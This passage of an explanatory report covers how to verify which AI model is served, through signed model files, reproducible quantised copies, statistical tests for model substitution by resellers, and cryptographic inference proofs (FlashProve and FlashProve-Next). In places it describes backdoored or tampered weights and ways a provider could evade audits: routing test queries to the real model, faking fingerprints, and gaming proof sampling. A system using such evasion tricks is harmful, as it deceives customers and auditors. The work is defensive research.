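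Hugging Face has a different system, described in *Signing commits with GPG*. Authors can sign individual changes to a repository with GPG, an older signing tool, and get a "Verified" badge. The signature helps show who made a change, because the underlying software lets anyone record one under someone else's name and email address. But the badge is optional, and a user who relies on it trusts Hugging Face to have checked the signature. As of late 2026, Hugging Face's overview of its security features lists signed changes, access controls and malware scanning, but no OMS check.

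Publishers can still use OMS on Hugging Face without the hub's help. IBM signed all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints there, according to its *granite 4 bets big on small models*. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) dates the release to early October 2025. IBM's instructions still describe signing as experimental.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared model hubs and found that only Hugging Face had active, documented security measures such as malware scanning. TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub relied on restricted file formats, and PyTorch Hub ran whatever code a repository contained.

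Signature checking lags behind signing. OpenSSF recommends verifying a model when it reaches the hub, when a company chooses it for an application and when a developer builds another model from it. Kliukovkin found that enforcement was still manual on the systems that download and run models. Red Hat ships a tool that checks signatures before a program starts, but administrators must label each workload they want it to cover. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used platform for running models, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

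Hashing a model's files during the download adds too little time to justify skipping it. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140 GB model, it added less than 0.1% to a transfer of about 37 minutes. Hashing the files afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read the whole model from disk again.

Kliukovkin also warns that an attacker can replace a model with an earlier version that has a known flaw, or with a different model from the same publisher, and the signature will still be valid. The checker therefore has to specify the model's name and version as well as the publisher.

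### Signing claims about training

A developer can train a backdoor into a model and sign it, and every signature check will pass. CoSAI notes that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. A signature on published files also doesn't show that a paid service is running them.

CoSAI wants publishers to sign more than a list of hashes. They could also sign a record of the process and inputs that produced the model, or of its score on a particular test. SLSA, a project that sets standards for software supply chains, describes such signed statements in *Software attestations*. Automated tools can check them against an organisation's rules, and companies already use them for ordinary software. In September 2025, CoSAI described support for such statements about models as a future feature of the OMS library. *Sentry* (2025), a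 research proposal, would apply Sigstore-style signatures to datasets as well as models.

The most ambitious proposal is Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, on March 31. It is an individual's proposal, which the IETF has not adopted as a standard. Sharif describes a chain of signed records, each with a hash of the one before it:

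- the training data, as the root of a Merkle tree of every document's hash;
- the finished weights;
- any compressed copy of the weights;
- the deployment, including a hardware attestation and a key for signing answers;
- each answer, with a hash of the prompt.

An auditor could start from one answer and follow the chain back to the training data. The provider could also prove that a particular document was in the data without publishing the rest.

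The chain is a fixed record of what the provider claimed, but the claims may still be false. In Sharif's sample record for training data, the provider itself fills in the field stating that all the documents are licensed. The design also wouldn't settle Buckmaster's question about the Codex drafts, because the list of training data could still be incomplete.

### Compressed copies

People who run models on their own computers often use a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, such as four instead of sixteen. Usually someone other than the developer makes this copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover the new file. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but their signature doesn't prove that they converted the original weights faithfully. To check this, an outsider has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

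*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to reliably repeat the conversion to GGUF. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but none had a full record of the software build used.

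Such details change the result. When a program multiplies two numbers and adds a third, some builds round once and others round twice. The tiny difference can lead the converter to use a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored file.

The researchers tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories and succeeded with one using the published details alone. Seven matched on standard x86 processors after the researchers supplied the correct rounding setting and the exact format of each part of the model. When they recomputed one model's calibration file from the same source text, they got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 parts of the quantised model. Publishers therefore need to provide the calibration file itself.

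A check that accepts small differences in the weights can miss changes that affect a model's output. Sharif's draft accepts such differences, with limits on the error in each layer. But Liu and Tsai altered a model by amounts too small for any of their three statistical tests to detect, and it began completing "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Checking a random sample isn't much safer. If an attacker changes one block in a million, a check of 10,000 random blocks has a 1% chance of finding it.

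Liu and Tsai propose that whoever makes a quantised copy of a model should sign a manifest of all the inputs and settings, so that others can independently repeat the conversion and publish the results in a public log. Some of the technology already exists. The tool ggufpacker can reproduce the copies it makes, and one compiler setting removed the rounding differences in most of the team's tests with no measurable loss of quality. In September 2026, that setting was still not the default in llama.cpp, the main software for making these files. Even if a rebuilt copy matched the published one exactly, this would not expose a developer who designed the original weights to misbehave only after quantisation.

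For models without signatures or records, Cisco released a free tool in April 2026 that looks for evidence of a model's origin in its weights. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that the tool compares two models' structure and numerical patterns, some of which survive further training. The comparison can reveal that a supposedly original model is a modified copy of another. But a copy with a backdoor may keep the same patterns, so a match doesn't show that the model is safe to use.

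## Testing from outside which model a paid service runs

Customers of a paid service can't check the model's files, as people who download a signed model can. They see only the text it returns, so a provider could charge for one model and answer with a cheaper one. Researchers have developed several ways to test for this from the text alone.

The risk is easiest to see among unofficial resellers. OpenAI doesn't offer its models directly in China, Russia or Iran, and many students and researchers find official prices too high, so resellers offer what they say are the same models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

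The team tested three of the 17 in late 2025, buying access to the same eight GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models from each. To identify what they had bought, they used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool. It sends questions that different models tend to answer differently, turns the answers into a list of numbers, and finds the known model whose numbers are closest.

In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the model the reseller had sold. In three more, LLMmap identified the right model, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official service. When the researchers tested LLMmap on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine models and missed 5% of the substitutions.

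Resellers charged for the mismatched models in three ways:

| Pricing pattern | Model sold | Closest match | Price compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information premium | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | More than 7 times |
| Discount substitution | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | The same |
| Resale markup | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 9% higher |

The second name is misleading, since the customer gets no discount. The reseller charges the full price of GPT-5 and apparently supplies a small open-weight model that costs far less to run. The researchers found no relation between a reseller's price and how much accuracy its customers lost.

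These matches are evidence of substitution but don't prove it. The two GPT-5 services that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A model with nine billion parameters should do far worse, so LLMmap may have misidentified the model, or the resellers may have sent the mathematics questions to a better one. One reseller's GPT-5 mini matched the full GPT-5, which costs more to run, so an attempt to save money is unlikely to explain that match.

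A service can also pass an identity test and still perform worse than the official one. Gemini 2.5 Flash from all three resellers matched the real model, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Statistical tests check whether a service's answers and a trusted copy's answers come from the same distribution, without identifying which model the service runs. Comparing one answer from each isn't enough, because language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model will often answer differently.

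Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The tester sends the same prompts to both sources several times and measures how similar the answers to each prompt are. If $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the trusted copy, whose distribution is $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ are two from the service, whose distribution is $Q$, then

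$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average and $k$ is the similarity of two answers. Gao and colleagues simply counted the positions at which both answers have the same character or token:

$$k(y,z) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = z_i\}$$

If both sources run the same model, the three averages cancel out and the result is zero. If they run different models, the result is positive, because answers usually resemble others from the same source more than those from the other source.

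With a limited number of answers, the estimate is rarely exactly zero, even for an honest service. The tester therefore pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the estimate. If the original estimate is higher than 95% of the recalculated ones, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected compressed, watermarked or otherwise altered models 77% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its versions passed. The paper discloses his role and says the company learned of the work only when it was published.

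A provider might notice someone sending the same prompt ten times, so Zhu, Ye and colleagues send each prompt to the service only once and use prompts from ordinary conversations (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025). The trusted copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times.

Each answer gets a score $s$ for how unexpected its words are to the trusted copy. The tester then works out where the service's answer to prompt $i$ falls among the $m = 100$ reference answers:

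$$u_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\}\right)$$

The symbol $\#$ means "the number of", and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts the values of $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model's values tend to bunch up. To measure the bunching, the tester sorts the $n$ values from smallest to largest and calculates

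$$\omega^2 = \frac{1}{12n} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{2i-1}{2n} - u_{(i)}\right)^2$$

Each term in the sum compares the $i$-th smallest value with where it would be if the values were perfectly evenly spaced. A large total means the service probably runs something else.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, this test was better than MMD at detecting copies of three models compressed to 4 bits per weight. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies, whose answers are much closer to those of the original models.

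### When only some answers come from another model

A provider can make detection much harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. Suppose a share $r$ of the answers comes from another model with distribution $R$. The customer then sees the mixture

$$Q = (1-r)P + rR, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q - P = r(R - P)$$

The difference between the service and the trusted copy is $r$ times what it would be under full substitution. MMD² is a squared distance, so it shrinks by $r^2$. The random error in its estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of requests. To detect the substitution, the tester needs the remaining difference to exceed that error:

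$$r^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R) \gtrsim \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N \gtrsim \frac{c}{r^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R)}$$

The constant $c$ depends on how many errors the tester will accept. A provider that swaps one answer in ten ($r = 0.1$) gives up 90% of the possible savings, but the test then needs about 100 times as many requests as for full substitution. If 50 requests would expose a complete swap, detecting substitution in 10% of answers would take about 5,000, and in 5% about 20,000. The rank-based test has the same problem, because the unevenness it measures also shrinks in proportion to $r^2$.

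Some substitutes are easier to find. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, consider a substitute that often gives answers the claimed model almost never would. If a fraction $q$ of the substitute's answers are giveaways of this kind, the chance of seeing none in $N$ requests is $(1 - rq)^N$. To see at least one with 95% probability, the tester needs at most

$$N = \frac{\ln 20}{rq}$$

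With $q = 0.5$, the test needs six requests to detect full substitution and 60 to detect a 10% share, a tenfold increase instead of a hundredfold one. But to keep false alarms below 5% over 60 requests, no more than about one in 1,200 of the real model's answers can look like a giveaway.

To find such answers, the researchers asked models for random digits and strings, because each model has its own biases when it tries to be random. They used 17 models available through the marketplace OpenRouter and mixed the answers themselves. For a typical pair of models, about 64 requests were enough to detect that 5% of the answers came from the other model, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and eight for 40%.

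This advantage mostly disappeared when they set the alarm threshold in advance to protect honest services, and the number of requests needed again rose roughly with $1/r^2$. With 80 requests, this stricter test detected a 30% share 85% of the time on average. That average excludes the 54 of 272 pairs that were hardest to tell apart, many of them closely related models.

### A provider that tries to avoid detection

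A provider can easily recognise a request for random digits and send it to the real model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well common methods work against a provider that is trying to hide a substitution:

- Classifiers that recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing when they had to tell a model from a compressed copy of itself.
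- Asking a model what it is rarely reveals its size, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" can make it give the wrong name.
- Compressed models scored almost the same as the originals on standard benchmarks. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.
- When a compressed copy supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one.

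A simpler test, turning off the randomness and comparing answers word for word, failed when Cai and colleagues tried it with 100 prompts. The commercial services' answers never exactly matched those of a local copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

The most informative software method uses the probabilities a model assigns to each token. These can reveal that a model has been compressed, but many providers don't publish them, and a dishonest provider that does could stop. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test works reliably against a determined provider, and that trusted execution environments (TEEs) offer stronger evidence if providers agree to use them.

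The rank-based test uses ordinary prompts, which makes an audit harder to spot, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it against a provider that knows how the test works. Fingerprints can also be faked, as other researchers showed by training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

### Honest services that fail the test

Tests can also flag a service that is running the right model. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the MMD test flagged a version of Mistral hosted by Hugging Face every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

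Other differences are harder to undo. Providers often don't publish how random they make the answers, whether they discourage repetition, or whether they add standing instructions of their own. In *API-TAIL*, an October 2026 paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, Mei, Tian and colleagues designed a test to allow for these unpublished choices. They required it to flag each honest service in no more than 10% of audits.

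Their method relies on the fact that a provider's settings tend to affect every answer, while partial substitution adds a few odd ones.

1. **Score each answer.** The tester runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising it finds each token. The score compares the total surprise with what the model would expect:

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

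Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, with expected value $H_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The temperature $T$ controls how random the model's choices are.

2. **Remove the overall shift.** The tester picks the temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero.
3. **Count the odd answers.** These are the ones that still score above 3.
4. **Compare the count with a threshold.** The tester simulates honest services with 16 to 19 different settings and finds the count that 95% of audits stay within under each one. The highest of these counts is the threshold.

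The team tried this on 26 services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. To measure detection, they replaced some of the claimed model's answers with real answers from other models. These are some of the detection rates when the substitute supplied 10% of the answers:

| Claimed model and substitute | Short answers, 200 requests | Short answers, 400 requests | Long answers, 200 requests | Long answers, 400 requests |
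|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% share at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations the team tried. An audit of that size cost less than 16 cents in fees and used two to eight minutes of GPU time. The team also adapted the MMD and rank-based tests to allow for the same range of honest settings, but neither detected a 10% share at all with 200 requests.

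The test did worst at detecting the previous version of Qwen when Qwen's own developer served it. With long answers, the test caught this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute supplied a quarter of the answers. The same model was much easier to catch when an outside provider served it, so how a provider runs a substitute can matter as much as which model it chooses.

The low false-alarm rate applies only to services with fairly ordinary settings. Mei and colleagues chose the 26 services using the providers' documentation and a short test, so they had no proof that these services were honest. They analysed ten less typical services separately. One openly adds its own instructions to every prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. With long answers, four of the five Gemma services that use 4-bit weights also exceeded the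 10% limit. A statistical test can't settle whether a 4-bit copy is still the model customers paid for, and customers may disagree about it.

Even a 10% false-alarm rate can produce many wrong accusations. If 100 of 1,000 services secretly replace a tenth of their answers, a test that catches 69% of such services would correctly flag 69, but it could also flag up to 90 of the 900 honest ones. Repeating the audit might not clear an honest service, because the setting that caused the first alarm would remain. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask a provider about its settings, but weak evidence of fraud by itself.

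### Finding a trusted copy

All these tests need a reliable reference to compare the service with. For MMD, a set of reference answers is enough, so a customer can compare a reseller with the official service, as Zhang and colleagues did. The rank-based test and API-TAIL require running the claimed model locally, which limits them to models with published weights.

Outsiders have no independent copy of the models behind OpenAI's or Anthropic's own services. A customer can save a set of answers and use MMD to check later whether the service has changed, as Gao and colleagues suggest. But this can't show that the service was running the advertised model when the answers were saved.

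A passing result also applies only to the period of the test, since a provider can switch models the next day. Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, but these are weak evidence of which model a customer is using today.

*DiFR* (2025) points out that the MMD and rank-based tests check only whether a set of outputs is statistically consistent with a model's distribution. Even when correct, they can show that a service probably uses another model for some requests, but not which model wrote a particular answer. To learn that, a customer needs the provider's cooperation, such as a cryptographic proof sent with the answer.

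## FlashProve: a cryptographic proof of which model answered

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that lets a provider prove that a particular reply came from model weights it committed to earlier. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a customer might want proof of which model answered because a routing service may secretly swap in a cheaper model, as some resellers appear to do, or an attacker may tamper with the text on a provider's server. Safety auditors also can't tell whether the model the public uses is the one they tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. It also notes that Anthropic had already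 publicly promised to build a prototype.

FlashProve shows only which model answered. The provider still reads every prompt, so customers get none of the privacy that Apple's and Meta's protected servers are meant to offer.

### Turning a model into exact arithmetic

A proof of this kind consists of exact equations, but language models normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round after every step. This rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU may change the order when it handles more requests at once, so the same model can produce slightly different numbers for the same prompt.

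FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The procedure then has five steps:

1. **Commit to the weights.** The provider applies a Reed–Solomon code, which stretches a list of numbers into a longer one so that changing one number changes a large share of the longer list. It builds a Merkle tree over the result and publishes a short commitment.
2. **Run the whole-number model.** The provider passes the text through it and keeps all the intermediate values.
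3. **Commit to those values.** After this, the provider can't adjust them to suit the questions that follow.
4. **Prove each operation.** For matrix multiplication, the proof uses random checks like the one worked out below. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, it uses a table of correct inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table.
5. **Check the proof.** The customer's software compares the proof with the commitment, the prompt and the reply. If the provider used other weights, the check fails.

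A proof reveals parts of the encoded list, but random masking keeps those parts from exposing the weights. This protection is temporary, so the provider eventually has to make a new commitment.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose a prover multiplies a small weight matrix $W$ by an input $X$ and reports the answer $Y$:

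$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad X = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

The verifier picks a random column of numbers $r$ and tests whether $W(Xr) = Yr$. With $r = (1, 3)$, the calculation is

$$Xr = \begin{pmatrix} 23 \\ 31 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W(Xr) = \begin{pmatrix} 85 \\ 193 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Yr = \begin{pmatrix} 19 + 66 \\ 43 + 150 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 85 \\ 193 \end{pmatrix}$$

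The two sides match. If the prover had reported 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 196 and the test would have failed.

The same test works on matrices of any size. Let $D$ be the difference between the reported answer and the true one. A wrong answer passes only if $Dr = 0$. If the answer is wrong, some row of $D$ has a nonzero entry in some position $j$. Once the verifier has chosen every other entry of $r$, only one value of $r_j$ makes that row's product with $r$ zero. FlashProve does its arithmetic modulo a prime $p$ close to $2^{64}$, so a wrong answer would pass this test with probability at most $1/p$, about one in 18 billion billion.

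Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications, while the test takes $3n^2$. For $n = 4{,}096$, the test needs about 1,365 times fewer multiplications.

The test works only if the prover fixes the answer before learning $r$. A prover who knew that $r$ would be $(1, 3)$ could report 40 and 51 in the bottom row, and the test would pass because $40 + 3 \times 51$ is also 193. When a provider sends a finished proof, no verifier is present to choose $r$, so both sides calculate it from a hash of the values the prover has committed to. Changing an answer therefore also changes $r$.

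This simple test still requires the verifier to read $W$, which a customer of a closed model can't do. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the method many proof systems use to avoid this, called sumcheck. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds of random questions. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only a few values derived from the weights, and the prover shows that these are consistent with the commitment.

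### The test on a 400-billion-parameter model

The team tested FlashProve on a third party's 4-bit copy of Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token, and the prover's work grows with that smaller number. The prover also loads the weights one layer at a time, so it can run on a single H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, along with about 290 GB of system memory.

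Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* report these measurements:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second |
| Proving one request alone | 17.4 tokens per second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
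| Verification | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary software | 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |

At these speeds, proving one 1,024-token request alone takes $1{,}024 / 17.41 \approx 59$ seconds. Proving a batch of 24 takes $24 \times 1{,}024 / 111.23 \approx 221$ seconds, or about nine seconds of GPU time per request, but each customer waits almost four minutes for the batch to finish.

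A million such requests would produce 18.8 terabytes of proofs and take one H100 about 107 days. Ordinary software could process the same text in less than two days of GPU time.

The overhead of 72 to 94 times is relative to vLLM, the ordinary software, processing the tokens as a prompt rather than generating them. Generating a reply one token at a time takes more GPU time, so the overhead relative to the total GPU time needed to serve customers would be lower.

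Proofs also don't have to slow down replies, because the provider can generate them afterwards. It could then prove only some of the replies. If it first committed to all of them and an auditor then picked 1% at random, the proofs would add 0.72 to 0.94 times the GPU time of the original processing. Roughly doubling the cost of processing prompts is still expensive, but it would be much easier to justify for a service with serious safety or legal requirements.

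The commitment also limits how many proofs a provider can make. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives the maximum as 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, consistent with the roughly 16 million that Anthropic reports. A provider that proved each request separately to reduce the delay would use up the commitment after 688,127 requests.

These proving times are far shorter than those of earlier systems. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100, an older GPU. zkGPT needed about 22 seconds for GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, though it ran on an ordinary processor. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick. At its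 batch speed, FlashProve would take about nine seconds, although the hardware may have differed.

The company Attestable reports speeds closer to FlashProve's, at 53 to 77 tokens per second, but has not published its code. Xia and colleagues list Attestable's test model as Gemma 4 31B.

### Why ordinary replies don't match

The proving speed is based on all the tokens that pass through the model, including the prompt. By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only one token, the whole-number model's top choice after a given text. Checking an entire reply requires an optional setting that verifies each of its tokens. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the researchers found no measurable difference in speed between the default and optional settings.

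The bigger problem is that commercial services normally run the floating-point model, often with some randomness in word choice. FlashProve compared the top choices of the whole-number model and the 16-bit floating-point model on two sets of text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The choices differed at 6.8% of positions in one set and 9.4% in the other.

Such differences quickly add up. If each token has a 6.8% chance of differing, and the differences are independent, a 100-token reply matches completely with probability

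$$(1 - 0.068)^{100} \approx 0.0009$$

or less than one in a thousand. It is therefore unsurprising that none of 192 ordinary replies from the floating-point model matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. The researchers scored these replies without generating full proofs for them. The result doesn't suggest that anyone swapped the model, but it does mean that a provider can't simply add strict proofs to its existing service.

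The provider could serve the whole-number model, so that customers receive exactly the text covered by the proof. But they would then be using a slightly different model from the one that developers and safety auditors had tested. FlashProve includes no results from standard task benchmarks, so it's hard to know how much quality would suffer.

The alternative is to accept tokens that aren't the top choice, within set limits. Ticong points out that such a proof doesn't establish how the text was generated. A cheaper model could write text to which the committed model also assigns a high probability, and the proof might still pass. Customers would need to know how strict the limits are before relying on the result.

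The prototype has several other limits:

- The text can't exceed 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, which is far shorter than many real conversations.
- It supports only mixture-of-experts models.
- It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, which many companies also keep secret.
- It doesn't check random sampling.
- If someone cuts a reply short, the remaining part can still pass as a complete, shorter reply.
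- The time a proof takes to generate could reveal information about the weights. Anthropic left this problem out of the current version.

A customer also needs a reliable source for the commitment. A dishonest service could commit to a cheap model, give it an expensive model's name and still produce valid proofs. For an open-weight model, the developer could sign the commitment when releasing the model. Only the provider can calculate the commitment for a closed model, so customers have to take its word for which model the commitment represents. Even then, the provider couldn't switch models later without changing the commitment, and an auditor could record which commitment its test results apply to.

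Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services, and the code's own documentation describes it as an unmaintained research artefact.

### What the Lean proofs cover

The team used Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove three properties of the protocol. Completeness means that an honest prover can produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge keeps the weights hidden.

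The release includes two verifiers. The slower one is written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster one, written in C++ for everyday use, has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof.

The program that generates the proofs has no formal guarantee either, so the formal results protect the customer more directly than they protect the provider. A bug in the program shouldn't cause a correct verifier to accept a false claim, because the verifier's checks don't depend on the prover working correctly. But a bug could prevent an honest provider from producing a proof, or leak the weights by applying the random masking incorrectly.

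A computer can confirm that a Lean theorem follows from its assumptions, but people have to decide whether the theorem describes the right thing. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The team included a visual tool to help outsiders inspect the theorems. Anthropic's model Claude had helped to optimise the system, which was one reason to publish statements that people could audit.

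### Checking samples of the normal computation

Within weeks, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, proposed a way to avoid the whole-number model. Song objects that a provider serving an ordinary floating-point model may be unable to produce a proof for an honest reply. Such failures could also leak information, since whether the provider can produce a proof depends partly on hidden values inside the model.

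FlashProve-Next, which is not an Anthropic project, keeps the normal serving software and adds a small component that records intermediate values while the model runs. The provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rules for choosing words. After the reply is finished, another program picks random pieces of the computation and proves that each is correct to within the expected rounding error. Each check starts from the recorded values, so small differences don't build up from one layer to the next.

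The commitment to hidden instructions could help detect a service that secretly makes a model reason less. A proof that covered only the weights would miss this, because the right model would still be running.

#### How many samples are enough

Suppose a share $s$ of the computation is wrong, weighted by its cost. A random sample misses the bad part with probability $1 - s$. If the samples are independent, all $k$ of them miss it with probability $(1-s)^k$, so the chance of catching the provider is

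$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

To keep the chance of a miss at or below $2^{-105}$, the number of samples must be at least

$$k = \frac{105}{-\log_2(1-s)}$$

If half the computation is wrong, each sample halves the chance of missing the error, so 105 samples are enough to reduce it to $2^{-105}$. If a tenth is wrong, each sample reduces the chance by only 10%. Since $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.152$, reaching the same bound takes $105/0.152 \approx 691$ samples.

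A miss chance of $2^{-105}$ may seem excessively small, but the provider can try many times. It selects the samples by hashing its own records, so it can change a random value in those records and get a different selection. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most

$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}$$

The system draws this many samples from each of three pools, for a total of 315 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 2,073 at a threshold of 0.1. Song estimates that proofs at the stricter setting require about 6.6 times the resources.

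If an outside party supplies the randomness, the provider can retry fewer times. For this case, Song allows for $2^{30}$ attempts and accepts a higher risk of error, just under one in a million. The system then needs only 153 samples, or 51 per pool.

#### What the thresholds allow

The guarantee applies only when the bad share reaches the threshold. Song writes that at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half the computation in a pool, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass.

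The sampling formula by itself gives such a provider much worse odds. If 49% of the computation were wrong, 105 samples would all miss it with a probability of about $2^{-102}$, too low for even $2^{64}$ attempts to make success likely. But if 10% were wrong, the samples would all miss it about once in 64,000 attempts, and a provider could automate that many attempts before sending the customer anything. A stated threshold of 0.5 therefore shouldn't reassure someone who is worried about a provider cheating on a tenth of the work.

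Song argues that realistic cheating usually affects much more than half of the computation. If a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, every piece of the computation is wrong. In Song's measurements, compressing the weights made 68% of the matrix operations fail, or all of them under a stricter count that includes the operations that follow.

A provider can save computation by leaving out words that receive very little of the model's attention, and the effect on what the system checks may be too small to distinguish from rounding. In tests on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, this could save up to 12–15% of the computation for texts of 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one additional value reduced the possible savings to 6–8% for the shorter texts and 19–37% for the longer ones.

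A stranger trick is to set the values for the earlier part of a conversation to zero after the first few layers. Later layers then do consistent arithmetic on zeros, so most of their checks pass. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing prompts, while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. Nobody has measured how much it would damage the replies. Song excludes the trick from the guarantee because its only use would be to fool the proof system, but a provider with a financial incentive might be willing to do that.

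FlashProve-Next has also produced complete proofs only for much smaller models than FlashProve has. With outside randomness, it took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce an 8 MiB proof of a response from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Tests on larger models covered only parts of the system or used reduced settings. Song has not yet completed the zero-knowledge argument for the newest version of the prover.

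The rounding allowances look more promising. In tests on five models, the system produced no false positives across 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations and 1.96 million rows of other operations. This matters because an honest service that occasionally failed its own checks would be hard to defend to customers.

### Sable proves the whole reply

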